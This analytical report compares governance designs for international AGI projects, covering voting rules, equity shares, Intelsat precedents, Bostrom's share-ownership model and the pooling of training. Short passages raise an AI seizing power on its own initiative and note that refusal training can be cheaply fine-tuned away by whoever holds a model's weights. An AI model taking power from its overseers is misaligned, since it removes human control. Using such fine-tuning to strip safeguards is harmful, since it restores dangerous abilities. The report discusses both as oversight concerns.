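MacAskill's plan gives the United States 52% of the equity and the other eight founders a combined 15%, and lets later investors buy 23%. It reserves the remaining 10% for countries in good standing, which are non-members that don't train frontier models without permission and don't attack any member. Votes are allocated by equity, except that companies get no votes for their shares.

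Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Its Banzhaf index for these decisions is 100 per cent, and every other member's is zero. MacAskill wants this partly because it makes decisions quick. In a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the plan, he also assumes that the project can't succeed without the United States and that the country would refuse to join with less influence.

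Under MacAskill's proposal, major decisions need two thirds of the votes, an idea he took from Intelsat. Intelsat's interim agreement, as published by the UK Foreign Office, listed fourteen matters on which the United States needed some allied support. MacAskill's draft treaty lists nine such matters.

| Subject | Intelsat's interim agreement (1964) | MacAskill's draft treaty (2026) |
|---|---|---|
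| Technology | Type of satellite system, standards for earth stations | Limits on the AI's constitution, which sets out its values and conduct |
| Contractors | Placing of contracts, the manager's pay | Which company develops AGI |
| Money | Budgets, accounts, charges to users, extra contributions | None |
| Use | Satellite launches | When to deploy a model, when to release its weights, whether companies receive the intellectual property |
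| Membership | New members' shares and financial terms, withdrawals | Whether to exclude a willing applicant, whether a non-member is in good standing |
| Rules | Recommending amendments, rules of procedure | Amendments, enforcement |

Intelsat and MacAskill's draft differ most in who controls the money. Intelsat's allied members had a say over budgets and what users paid. In MacAskill's draft, the United States could apparently set the budget and order the next training run by itself. It would have to follow a responsible scaling policy, adopted by a two-thirds vote of the members, that ties safety measures to what the models can do, but the allies would not vote on individual runs.

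Pausing isn't on the list either, so the allied founders could neither order a pause nor prevent one, although the chance to pause is one of MacAskill's reasons for wanting a lead. And if "deploy" covers only the release of a model to outside users, the United States could decide alone to use a new model for AI research inside the project, which might be the most important decision the project ever makes.

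### What the United States needs for two thirds

Suppose governments hold all 100 points and all the points carry votes. The United States holds 52 and other countries hold 48. A two-thirds majority requires 66.67 points, so the United States needs another 14.67 from other countries. It also has a veto, because the other countries can't reach 66.67 without it.

The other eight founders could supply the missing votes by themselves. Together they have 15 points, a third of a point more than necessary, so if each has more than a third of a point, all eight must agree.

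MacAskill doesn't divide the 15 points among the eight countries. An equal split would give each country 1.875 points. A split by size of economy would give New Zealand only about 0.2, because it produces a little over 1 per cent of the eight countries' combined output, and the United States would then not need New Zealand's vote. New Zealand would also miss a seat on the board of governors, because MacAskill limits seats to countries with more than 1 per cent of the investment. Intelsat let small members combine their shares to qualify for a joint seat, but MacAskill doesn't propose that.

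The project would begin with none of the 23 points sold. If the 33 points outside the founding group counted towards the total before anyone could vote with them, and the eight split their 15 points equally, every major decision would need all nine founders. The United States, with 52 points, and New Zealand, with fewer than two, would then each have a Banzhaf index of one ninth for these decisions.

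MacAskill probably doesn't intend that, since it would let any founder stop the project from deploying a model. The natural alternative is to count only the shares that carry votes, but that leads to the opposite extreme.

| Shares that count | Total points | Two thirds | US share | Extra points the US needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 points | 100 | 66.67 | 52.0% | 14.67 |
| Founders' and reserved points, with none sold to governments | 77 | 51.33 | 67.5% | None |
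| Founders' points only | 67 | 44.67 | 77.6% | None |
| Founders' points and all 23 points for sale, with governments as the buyers | 90 | 60.00 | 57.8% | 8.00 |

It isn't clear whether the reserved points carry votes. MacAskill's draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members but not for outsiders, which suggests that the points don't. This makes little difference at the start, because the United States has more than two thirds of the votes whether or not the reserved points count.

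The United States could then make every major decision alone. It could exclude China or any other applicant, choose the company that builds AGI, and release the weights. It could also amend the treaty, including the voting rules, before anyone else had bought a share. The draft doesn't protect governments from amendments they haven't accepted, as a treaty between governments normally would.

How long the United States could reach a two-thirds majority alone would depend on who bought the remaining points. Its 52 points are exactly two thirds of 78. If the reserved points carried votes, it would lose that majority once governments had bought more than one point. If they didn't, governments would have to buy more than 11. Sales to companies wouldn't affect the majority, so an American government that wanted to keep it could sell to companies first. The draft doesn't seem to prevent this.

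Abstentions raise the same problem. On ordinary matters, Intelsat counted only the votes that members cast. If MacAskill's project did this for major decisions, and governments held all 100 points, abstentions worth 22 points would leave 78 votes, and the United States would again have two thirds by itself.

MacAskill's summary gives the United States "52% of votes", which is correct only if all 100 points count. He also wants real limits on American power over the most important decisions. Both suggest that he meant the full total. A treaty could avoid the ambiguity by fixing each country's votes separately from its shares. In *AGI and World Government*, Forethought recommends fixed voting power and argues against giving every country, or every person, one vote. But fixed votes would be harder to combine with MacAskill's plan to attract investors by selling them influence.

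### The assent of six founders

In MacAskill's summary, a major decision needs the agreement of two thirds of the founding members as well as two thirds of the votes. The table explaining his proposal repeats the founding-member requirement, but the draft treaty omits it and requires only two thirds of "vote share".

The omission looks accidental. The treaty text also leaves out the board of governors and the kill switches, both of which MacAskill proposes elsewhere in the same note. But governments would sign the treaty, not the summary, so a negotiator for the allies would need to notice the difference.

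The requirement that "two thirds of founding members" agree most naturally means that each founder counts once, whatever its shares. Six of the nine founders must then agree, so the United States needs five of the other eight, and any four of them can block it. If the requirement instead meant two thirds of the founders' equity, the United States would satisfy it alone.

The eight founders other than the United States are four Five Eyes members and four chip countries. The United States and either group make five founders, one short of the six needed for a major decision. Every major decision would need at least one country from each group, so either group could block a decision by voting together against it.

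The effect on the Banzhaf index is large. The figures below apply before any sale to outside governments, provided the eight allies have equal shares.

| Rule for major decisions | United States | Each other founder |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds of all 100 points, with only the founders voting | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| Two thirds of the points that carry votes | 100% | 0% |
| Two thirds of the points that carry votes, plus the assent of six founders | 24.9% | 9.4% |

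The figures in the last row come from counting how often each member is essential to a group containing the United States and at least five of the eight allies. There are 93 such groups, and the United States is essential to all of them. Each ally is essential only when exactly four other allies have joined it and the United States, which happens in 35 groups. The total is 93 + 8 × 35 = 373, so the figure is 93/373 for the United States and 35/373 for each ally.

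These figures probably understate American influence. The United States could offer chips or trade concessions to whichever five allies asked for least, while an ally that held out for more would risk being left out of the deal. The allies would do better by bargaining as a group.

The assent rule also changes the position of countries that buy in later. In one example, governments have bought all the available shares, all 100 points carry votes, and there are four blocs: the United States with 52 points, the other founders with 15, the later investors with 23 and the countries in good standing with 10. Without the assent rule, the United States can reach two thirds with either the other founders or the later investors. The Banzhaf index gives the United States 60 per cent of the voting power and those two blocs 20 per cent each. The countries in good standing have zero because their 10 points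 never change the result.

Under the assent rule, the United States has half the power, the other founders acting together have the other half, and the later investors have none. The later investors could own 23 per cent of the project and never affect a major decision while the other founders stayed united. They could affect decisions if the founders disagreed. For example, the United States and five allies with equal shares would have 61.4 points and would need 5.3 more. A finance minister deciding whether to buy shares would therefore have reason to ask how often the founders were likely to disagree.

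### Intelsat's solution

Intelsat had a simpler way to make the United States seek allied support. Decisions on the fourteen listed matters needed the largest member's votes plus at least 12.5 more. The United States had to find the same 12.5 votes from other members however many countries joined and however small its own share became, which avoided the difficulty in MacAskill's two-thirds rule.

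Forethought gives a starting American share of 60.1 per cent, which is probably slightly too low. It also says that the share could never fall below 50.5 per cent, but giving newcomers 17 per cent would have cut 60.1 to 49.9. A starting share of 61 would have fallen to 50.6. With that starting share, the other members would have had 39 per cent, and the United States would have needed almost a third of their votes. MacAskill's rule also requires almost a third of the other votes if all 100 points are in use, but nearly all of the other founders' votes if only those founders can supply the votes needed.

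The 12.5-point requirement was meant to make the United States seek at least some European support, since Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 per cent between them. But the Europeans couldn't block the early satellites indefinitely, because the requirement fell to 8.5 points if the members hadn't agreed within 60 days on the type of satellite system, or on certain budgets, contracts or launches. The United States could then go ahead with Canada, Australia and Japan.

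The United States could win an ordinary vote alone, but it still needed other members to attend, because a meeting of the governing committee was valid only if the members present had at least 8.5 votes more than the largest member. MacAskill's draft has no such attendance rule, though it would be an easy way to guarantee that the allies at least heard about ordinary decisions before the United States made them.

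The 1971 treaty, reproduced in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), set a stricter test for bringing in the permanent terms. Two thirds of the members had to accept the treaty, and those members had to hold two thirds of the shares. The United States' share gave it a veto, but it also needed the consent of dozens of small countries.

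Intelsat's permanent terms tied each member's investment to its use of the satellites. One body gave every country one vote, and two others were based on shares. Intelsat later capped the American vote at 40 per cent. If MacAskill's project adopted the same cap when its interim terms ended, and the other members held the remaining 60 per cent, the United States could still veto major decisions but could no longer make ordinary ones alone.

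### Rules in the other plans

The allies in the Allied Public-Private Partnership would have no votes, so their Banzhaf index would be zero. Belfield argues that they would still have influence, because they could leave and the United States would have to keep most of them broadly supportive. Officials would also have to produce evidence and discuss it with several governments, which might lead to better decisions than a secret national project would make.

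An ally can threaten to leave over something as serious as the next $50 billion cluster, but hardly over every safety test. Leaving can also be expensive. An Intelsat member could leave on three months' notice, but had to pay what it already owed and a sum towards the future costs of existing contracts. The remaining members then divided its share among themselves, so leaving in protest at American control would have increased the American vote. The allies in Belfield's partnership would need better terms, such as a right to keep using models they had already paid for.

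Under the Centre for Future Generations' proposal for a CERN for AI, no country would dominate the board of member representatives. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that votes could depend partly on investment and major decisions could need a weighted supermajority. The board would appoint the executive director, set the terms of membership and approve plans to train much larger models or distribute them more widely. It would stay out of daily management, because governments might otherwise steer money towards their own industries.

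The proposals would base votes partly on investment but don't specify how much. If there were 33 founders, with half the votes divided equally and half allocated by investment, each country would start with 1.5 per cent of the votes. A country that paid a fifth of the money would have 11.5 per cent in total. Three such countries would together have 34.5 per cent, just enough to block a two-thirds decision, but none could block it alone.

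Petropoulos and colleagues also suggest an extra seat for the European Commission, which would break ties. The tie-breaking vote would probably matter little, because exact ties are rare when votes have different weights, and a casting vote can't pass a proposal that falls short of a supermajority. The seat might still annoy Britain, Switzerland and Canada, which would be founders but have no part in choosing the Commission.

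The original CERN is more egalitarian. Each member state has one vote in its Council, whatever it pays. Most decisions need a simple majority, but the budget needs two thirds and admitting a new member needs unanimity. Under simple majority voting, five of MacAskill's nine founders could outvote the United States. Equal voting works for CERN, where the largest contributor pays only about a fifth of the budget, but a country paying for more than half of a frontier AI project would be very unlikely to accept it.

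The MAGIC proposal doesn't specify a voting rule. Hausenloy and colleagues promise that countries at risk of exclusion from the AI race would have meaningful influence and that all members would share the benefits. Whether that influence was meaningful would depend on details they leave out. Small countries could control the world's only advanced AI laboratory if each member had one vote, but they might have no more influence than Intelsat's smallest members if votes were based on money or computing power.

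The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy borrows from the European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries founded in 1951 to manage their coal and steel industries together. Its executive, the High Authority, could act without asking every government about every decision. A council of ministers could constrain it on important matters, and a parliamentary assembly could dismiss it. The strategy would give its world body a similar executive. A sufficiently large minority of members could vote to pause AI development against the executive's wishes. More severe penalties for breaking the rules would need broader support.

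### Speed and restraint

MacAskill argues that the US should control ordinary decisions because somebody has to run the project. Nine governments can't debate every hiring decision or chip order, and a rival might catch up while they tried. But speed matters less for major decisions, because a project with the lead he wants could usually wait for six founders to agree without losing it.

Intelsat offers mild evidence that a project can move quickly even when it needs allied votes. It had satellite coverage of every continent by 1969, five years after its founding. Forethought notes that Intelsat's members made most decisions unanimously. But they had much less to fight about than the members of an AI consortium would. Choosing the wrong type of satellite would have wasted money and time, whereas releasing the weights of a dangerous model might do irreversible harm.

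One quota for every major decision seems too crude. A high quota makes sense for releasing weights or amending the treaty, because a mistake would be hard to reverse. For more urgent matters, the members could copy Intelsat's 60-day rule. If six founders hadn't agreed on a contractor after 60 days, for example, the requirement could fall to five. The United States could then proceed with either its Five Eyes partners or the chip countries. This would prevent a long deadlock, but each group would lose its veto, and the chip countries might reasonably reject the rule.

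Stopping differs from other decisions because members can reverse an unnecessary pause. The Multi-Sovereign strategy gives about 30 per cent of members as an illustrative threshold for switching off computing equipment remotely, though it allows for a figure above one half. Among nine founders, 30 per cent would mean three governments. They might act on a danger that the leading country preferred to ignore, but they could also halt the project over an unrelated trade dispute or under pressure from a rival. A pause that expired after a few weeks unless more members supported it would reduce the risk of abuse but also provide less protection.

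None of these quotas would help if the United States broke the rules. Enforcement is a major decision in MacAskill's draft, so the United States could veto any action against it. The members could fix this by barring a country from voting on its own conduct. The other governments would then have at most 48 points and would need 32 to act. Similarly, the institution that Petropoulos and colleagues propose could suspend a member's voting rights for misconduct. With such a rule, the members of MacAskill's project could pass a resolution against the United States, but half of the computing power would still be on American soil.

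## Foreign ownership through company shares

Most of the plans ask governments to create a new institution. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, suggests that foreigners could buy shares instead. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people, funds and governments anywhere could own part of them. Bostrom describes this as basically the status quo, only closer to its ideal form. He doesn't have great confidence in the model and mainly wants people to compare it with the others. It has five elements:

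1. The companies welcome investors from everywhere, including rival states, perhaps with a limit of 20 per cent for any one country.
2. The host government limits its own power to take the companies over. It could promise not to nationalise them, impose punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell, and the companies could keep some data centres and model weights abroad.
3. The companies strengthen their own governance, for example with boards that meet more often and have staff to check on management.
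4. The host government sets safety rules and can stop a company from developing or releasing a dangerous model.
5. Governments add international agreements where they can.

Bostrom leaves open whether there should be one company or several. If there were only one, the host government might have to ban its competitors or merge them into it, which would create the kind of monopoly that Belfield and MacAskill want. Several companies would be much closer to the present situation.

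Foreign governments could join by buying shares, without a sponsor or a vote of the founders. But some shares could carry more votes than others, and Bostrom suggests reserving the shares with more votes for citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI. In his example, shares carry one, ten or 1,000 votes, and the 1,000-vote shares are for founders and other key parties. Someone who owned 0.1 per cent of the company in 1,000-vote shares could outvote everyone else if all the other shares had one vote.

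### Companies compared with treaties

Bostrom's case for selling shares to foreign investors is strongest if AGI is near, because they can buy shares in a listed company today, while Intelsat's permanent terms took four years to put in place. Investors also provide the money, so governments don't have to. Bostrom expects AI companies to resist this model less than one that nationalises them or sets up a public competitor.

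| Alternative | Claimed advantage of shares | What Bostrom concedes |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | Foreigners can own a part, and both the company and the government can stop a dangerous model | Rivals may still build their own AI, because the United States could refuse to sell them the best models |
| CERN | It is quicker to set up, and there is no international staff to guard against spying | A joint project might be fairer and more acceptable to the great powers |
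| Intelsat | Private investors can take part, and influential owners have a reason to resist a seizure | A treaty body may seem more legitimate, and other countries' profits might escape American tax |

Bostrom also thinks property law may bind the United States better than a treaty would. The McMahon Act of 1946, which cut Britain off from American atomic technology, broke a written agreement between Roosevelt and Churchill. Even when a treaty has been ratified, American courts follow a later act of Congress that conflicts with it. But the Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes, and foreign shareholders can sue for it.

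Owning shares protects an investor's money better than its influence. Bostrom cites the United States' seizure of the Black Hills from the Sioux in the 1870s as an example of a broken treaty. In 1980 the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux $100 million, which they have refused because they want the land. Similarly, a government that bought shares to have a say over AGI might find that a court could award it only the price of the shares.

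Courts can still restrain the government in other ways. According to *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a federal court ruled in August 2026 that the Department of War's supply-chain designation of Anthropic was unlawful retaliation. The ruling supports Bostrom's faith in American law, but the case also shows that the government will use security powers against a leading AI company.

Bostrom also argues that shares would spread ownership more evenly than a national project would. He measures this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 if one person owns everything. If all Americans, who are 4.2 per cent of the world's people, owned a project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that the coefficient for share ownership worldwide is perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. That is a modest improvement,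 and it applies to votes only if they are allocated in proportion to ownership.

### Listings and sovereign funds

Two companies with frontier models went public in 2026. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic followed on 19 November, priced to value the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Anthropic (2026) put the public sale at $93.5 billion and a simultaneous private sale at $26 billion. Six of the seven private buyers were American technology companies, and the seventh was TSMC Partners, part of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC.

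Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, have been listed for years, though small groups control both. OpenAI announced in June that it had filed confidentially for a listing, but on 4 December EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) still described the listing as potential.

Sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of states, bought stakes before the listings. Singapore's GIC is one of Anthropic's largest investors and will keep a stake, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026). Abu Dhabi's MGX invested in OpenAI in October 2024. That December, xAI named MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority among its investors, and Anthropic named the Qatari fund as an investor in September 2025. The xAI and Anthropic announcements did not include the size of these stakes or any voting or board rights.

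Anthropic's share structure limits what a fund can do at the company. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its stock market listing, describes five classes of shares.

| Class | Holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | Yes | 49.9 per cent of the general vote, divided among all Class A shares |
| N | Mainly business partners | Yes | None, unless the law requires them |
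| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1 per cent of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Limited matters only |

The trust is a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the trust elects four of the seven directors and that the founders control the general vote, which elects the other three. A sovereign fund therefore can't elect a director, however many shares it buys. Amazon and Google owned 14.6 and 13.4 per cent of the company just after the listing, before a small dilution, and their Class N shares have no general vote. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, which would still leave outside investors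 without control.

Arrangements like this are common. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. They also weaken Bostrom's argument about equality. Suppose ownership of Anthropic's Class A shares were as unequal as he estimates for shares worldwide, with a coefficient of 0.91. Since seven people control 50.1 per cent of the general vote, the coefficient for votes would be about

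1 − 0.499 × (1 − 0.91) ≈ 0.955.

That is almost the same as his figure for a project that only Americans own. Shareholders' money would be spread more widely than in a national project, but their votes would be spread hardly any more widely.

### What 5 per cent would buy

A foreign state that bought 5 per cent of a company with Anthropic's structure would pay about $75 billion at the November valuation. If the company earned $100 billion and paid federal corporate tax at 21 per cent, the US government would receive $21 billion without owning any shares. If the company then distributed the remaining $79 billion, the foreign state would receive $3.95 billion, before any tax on the dividend.

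The state's share of the general vote would depend on how many of the company's shares carried votes. If all the other investors also held Class A shares, the state would have 5 per cent of 49.9 per cent, or about 2.5 per cent. If a third of the company's shares were Class N, it would have 3.7 per cent. Its Banzhaf index would be zero in both cases, because the founders hold a majority of the votes. The filing warns that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

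There are two exceptions. If most of the founders can't agree, their share follows the split among Class A votes, so the state's votes could matter. The founders' share also disappears once fewer than three of them have remained in their holding company for 90 days. After that, the public shareholders would control the general vote, but the trust would still choose most of the board.

American law could reduce the state's influence further. Bostrom describes how the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States can block a foreign purchase of a controlling stake, and sometimes of a large minority stake. It can also allow a purchase on condition that the investor gives up votes or access to information. A passive 5 per cent holding would be fairly easy to accept on those terms. A government worried about AGI would want a board seat or regular briefings on unreleased models, and those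 would be much harder to accept.

Owning shares wouldn't entitle the state to use the company's models either. Bostrom accepts that the US government may restrict exports of the most capable AI. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its filing that new rules could stop it from serving customers linked to China. A state could therefore own 5% of a laboratory and still be unable to buy access to its best model. The restriction might also reduce the company's sales and the value of the state's shares.

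A state might get more influence from a contract than from shares. Anthropic's suppliers have no votes, but Zinner notes that their contracts set conditions on when the company can draw financing and what happens if it doesn't pay its rent. AMD had agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic installed AMD chips. A government that supplied land, electricity or data centres could similarly bargain for guaranteed access to models.

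### Objections and Bostrom's replies

One objection is that the host government keeps most of the control. Bostrom replies that critics should compare his model with realistic alternatives, such as an American Manhattan Project, which would give other countries no shares and more reason to race. He admits that shares wouldn't currently persuade America's rivals to abandon their own projects, though they might make those projects smaller or less urgent. For stronger protection, he suggests giving several foreign countries joint control of a kill switch in American data centres. But Washington would have to accept that arrangement, and MacAskill doubts it would do so even for allies. The safeguard that would help foreign owners most therefore requires the kind of political agreement that share ownership was supposed to avoid.

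On the forum LessWrong, a reader of the paper asked whether the model could work in China, where investors have weaker protection. Bostrom answered that a Chinese version would by definition include reasonably reliable property rights. He thought China's legal system made that version less likely, but not less desirable. His reply is consistent, but it means the model's appeal depends on a promise of reliable property rights that few governments could credibly make.

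Poor countries can't afford to buy many shares. Even 0.1 per cent of Anthropic would have cost about $1.5 billion in November. Bostrom says that these countries would probably have even less influence over a national project, and that charities or international bodies could buy shares for them. Taxes and foreign aid could also spread the gains. He adds that if AGI made its owners rich enough to own galaxies, a single slightly generous owner could provide for everyone alive.

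Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and the company has put about 5 per cent of its stock into a Public Benefit Fund. These gifts could be very large, but the recipients would have no more say over AI than they have now.

Some readers objected to the owners' windfall itself. One had refused to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, for fear of encouraging a dangerous technology. This reader thought the model would reward people who had increased the risk of catastrophe. Bostrom replied that there should be a presumption against confiscating gains made under the existing rules. He would allow higher taxes on the largest fortunes, perhaps an extra 10 per cent on gains above $1 trillion, as long as the rates didn't approach 100 per cent.

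Another reader asked what would stop a company from using AGI to seize power, or the AI from seizing power by itself. Bostrom answers that the company and the host government can each refuse to proceed, whereas in a Manhattan Project only the government can. This is an advantage if the two are independent. But he also expects very fast progress to require unusually close cooperation between them, and in the single-company version the government might also be suppressing the company's competitors. If the company and the government wanted the same thing, foreign shareholders would have no veto of their own.

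Bostrom says that every model for building AGI carries the danger of an AI acting on its own initiative. The kind of halt Barnett and Scher want would address this danger more directly, and Bostrom agrees that anyone who wants to stop AGI completely should presumably choose something else. He thinks developers are more likely to make AI safe than governments are to shut it down.

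## Which functions are pooled and which stay national

Shareholders in an AI company have no guaranteed right to use its models. A consortium could give its members that right, but they would first have to agree on which work to do together and which to leave to each country.

Developers of frontier AI first need chips. Pre-training, the initial large-scale training, then turns an enormous amount of text and other data into a general base model. Fine-tuning, a much shorter round of training on selected examples, adapts that model to a particular job or changes how it responds to users. Someone has to test the result for dangerous abilities, and someone has to deploy it, which means running it for users. Armed forces may want their own version. Developers may also want domain data, such as hospital records or factory logs, which the owners seldom publish.

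All the plans for a joint project pool the initial training, but they divide the other functions differently. "Not assigned" in the table means that the plan doesn't settle who would do the work.

| Function | Belfield's partnership | MacAskill's draft treaty | Oxford blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supply | Pooled: the newest chips go to the project first | The project gets priority, but members can also buy frontier chips | Members' existing and planned data centres, with some joint use |
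| Initial training | Pooled | Pooled, and members need permission for large runs of their own | Pooled |
| Fine-tuning | National, by licensed bodies, if members receive the weights | Not assigned | National, mostly by companies |
| Safety testing | Pooled, with inspection of the licensed bodies | Pooled, under a common safety policy | Not assigned |
| Deployment | Central remote access or licensed national bodies | Members decide jointly when to deploy | Left to the members |
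| Military use | The United States has first access | Not assigned | Not assigned, though members should have access that nobody can revoke |
| Domain data | Not assigned | Not assigned | Partly pooled |

MAGIC would pool the most, because a single institution would do all the world's advanced AI development.

### Training costs and inference costs

Abecassis and colleagues propose sharing training but leaving inference where the users are, because training costs the same however many people use the model, while inference costs grow with use.

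Suppose countries A, B and C have 60 million, 30 million and 10 million users. Training a model costs $6 billion, and serving each user costs $50 a year.

| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference for one year | $3.0bn | $1.5bn | $0.5bn | $5bn |
| Inference plus separate training | $9.0bn | $7.5bn | $6.5bn | $23bn |
| Inference plus joint training, split equally | $5.0bn | $3.5bn | $2.5bn | $11bn |
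| Inference plus joint training, split by users | $6.6bn | $3.3bn | $1.1bn | $11bn |

Joint training saves $12 billion, the price of the two training runs that the countries no longer need. In general, *n* countries save (*n* − 1) × *F*, where *F* is the cost of one run. The smallest country, C, has the most to gain per user, since on its own it would pay $650 per user, while A would pay only $150. The countries would still have to negotiate how to split the training bill. A saves $4 billion under an equal split and $2.4 billion under a split by number of users, which is better for C.

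The saving from joint training doesn't grow with use. If people in all three countries used the model ten times as much, inference would cost $50 billion, and joint training would cut the total bill by 18 per cent instead of 52. Training would have to become much more expensive for pooling to cut the bill by the same share as before. Abecassis and colleagues expect training costs to grow by a factor of 2.4 each year.

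Spreading the cost of training over more users also favours the companies that the consortium wants to escape. The three countries have 100 million users between them, so training costs them $60 per user. A company with a billion users could recover the same cost at $6 each. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that high training costs and low serving costs tend to produce markets where one or two suppliers take most of the business. Pooling is therefore much cheaper than building alone, but it may well cost more than buying from an American company, in which case members would be paying extra for control.

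Safety testing is partly a fixed cost too. Checking whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon costs about the same whether people use the model in one country or ten, so pooling that work would save the members money. But a government may not trust tests run by the people who built the model. Belfield's proposals for domestic regulation would have national AI safety institutes run independent tests and let regulators block the release of a model that failed.

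### Licensed national bodies

If the members of Belfield's partnership wanted their own copies of the model, a licensed company or agency in each country would receive the weights and fine-tune them. Users would get faster responses from a nearby data centre. The partnership's old chips would be good enough for inference, but the licensed bodies would struggle to train a rival model on them.

Belfield extends the comparison with enriched uranium sent to power stations by proposing that a new International AI Agency inspect the partnership, the transfers and the licensed bodies. In the 1950s, President Eisenhower proposed a stronger arrangement for nuclear material, in which an international bank would hold it. Governments instead set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which mostly inspects material that countries hold themselves. That history suggests that members would want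 to hold the weights themselves.

Model weights are much harder to safeguard than reactor fuel. A country can't make a bomb directly from fresh reactor fuel. It has to enrich the uranium further, or use the fuel in a reactor and then separate out the plutonium, and both methods need specialised plants. A body licensed to hold the weights, by contrast, would receive a complete model. Developers usually restrict a model by training it to refuse dangerous requests, but this doesn't reliably remove the dangerous knowledge. Someone with the weights can fine-tune the model to answer those requests, using a tiny fraction of the computing power needed for the original training. Theft is also harder to detect, because copying a file leaves the original in place, while inspectors can weigh uranium and notice that some is missing.

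The central laboratory could leave dangerous material out of the initial training, so that less of it could be restored later. That would make the model less useful to legitimate biologists, and a capable government could put the material back. It would be safer for the partnership to keep the weights and fine-tune the model on examples that members send in. Its staff could then reject dangerous requests, but each government would have to show them its data and would have no model if the partnership cut it off.

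MacAskill's draft for Forethought sets a stricter standard than Belfield does. It counts a model as secure only if nobody could realistically modify it to make it unsafe. If engineers can't build such a model, a project that kept to its stated purpose would have to withhold the weights of any dangerous model from its members, and most fine-tuning would have to happen inside the project.

National fine-tuning also increases the amount of testing needed. A partnership can test its base model thoroughly, but the public would use the versions that licensed bodies had made from it. If ten bodies each made five versions, inspectors would have fifty models to examine every time the partnership trained a new base model.

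### Adaptation by members' companies

In the Oxford blueprint, Abecassis and colleagues propose that the partners share the initial training and leave AI companies in the member countries to do the fine-tuning, build applications and specialise in particular industries. They compare the shared model to roads and public utilities, which companies don't each have to build for themselves and so can concentrate on more valuable work.

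This division should be popular with companies that have never trained a frontier model. But a company such as Mistral, which trains its own models in France, might see the partnership as a publicly funded competitor.

Abecassis and colleagues would let members choose how to deploy the models based on the use, the cost and how much independence they want. A tax authority could run its version on government machines, while a retailer could rent access from a cloud company.

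Secrecy is a problem for this arrangement. Leading developers protect their methods as trade secrets because a patent would reveal them, and Abecassis and colleagues want the founding agreement to cover secrets that the partners develop together. A company can adapt a model better if it knows how the partnership trained it, but if dozens of companies in ten countries know, competitors will probably find out too.

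The blueprint also does not specify who would test the adapted models. If each government tested its own companies' models, a company that expected to fail in one member country could move to another with easier tests. The members could prevent that with a common standard, but they would give up some of the national freedom that the plan is meant to protect.

### Permission above 10²⁷ FLOP

In MacAskill's summary of his plan, members would ban all frontier training runs outside the project. His draft treaty is milder and would let a member train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP if the project approved and the member accepted oversight to verify that it wasn't giving the model "the capability to meaningfully automate AI R&D". An AI that can do AI research could help its owner catch up with the project, so this is the ability he most wants to keep inside it. Members could still buy frontier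 chips, train smaller models and run finished ones.

The threshold is high enough that universities and most companies would never need permission. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy about 320,000 chips for three months. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost about $1.4 billion, slightly more than Abecassis and colleagues projected for the leading run of 2026.

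Overseers would find the condition on AI research harder to apply than the compute threshold. A weather model would pass easily, but a model that is good at programming and mathematics is already useful to AI researchers, and overseers would have to decide when helping becomes automating. They might also discover too late that a model can automate research. Belfield points out that people often learn what a model can do only after training it. Governments use compute thresholds because they can measure compute before training.

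Control over permissions would also be very uneven. MacAskill's list of major decisions doesn't include approving a run or changing the threshold, so a simple majority would presumably be enough for either. The United States, with 52 per cent of the votes, could then approve an American company's run and refuse a Japanese one.

A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given level of ability halves every year, then after three years a developer could stay just under 10²⁷ FLOP and train a model that would have taken eight times as much at the start. MacAskill thinks training efficiency could improve 100,000-fold within a year. A model that once needed 10²⁷ FLOP would then need 10²², which eight H100s could supply in about five weeks.

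MacAskill would let the project adjust the threshold for this reason, and in that situation the threshold would have to fall a long way. But inspectors who can watch a few enormous data centres can't watch every building with eight chips in it. Belfield instead expects regulatory thresholds to rise over time so that they affect only a few frontier systems. Rapid progress would make it impossible both to spare small developers by raising the threshold and to keep the danger roughly constant by lowering it.

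The draft doesn't specify how the threshold applies to fine-tuning. For example, the project might train a model with 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and a member might then use 10²⁴ FLOP to adapt it. If the original training counts toward the threshold, every adaptation needs permission, however harmless. Counting only the new training would let members make any ordinary adaptation without permission, including one that restores a dangerous ability.

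### Armed forces

The plans contain little about military use, although it is one of the main reasons governments care about frontier AI. Belfield expects the United States to have first access, as with the F-35. That would suit the Pentagon, but an ally would be helping to pay for a model that its own forces might receive late or in a weaker version.

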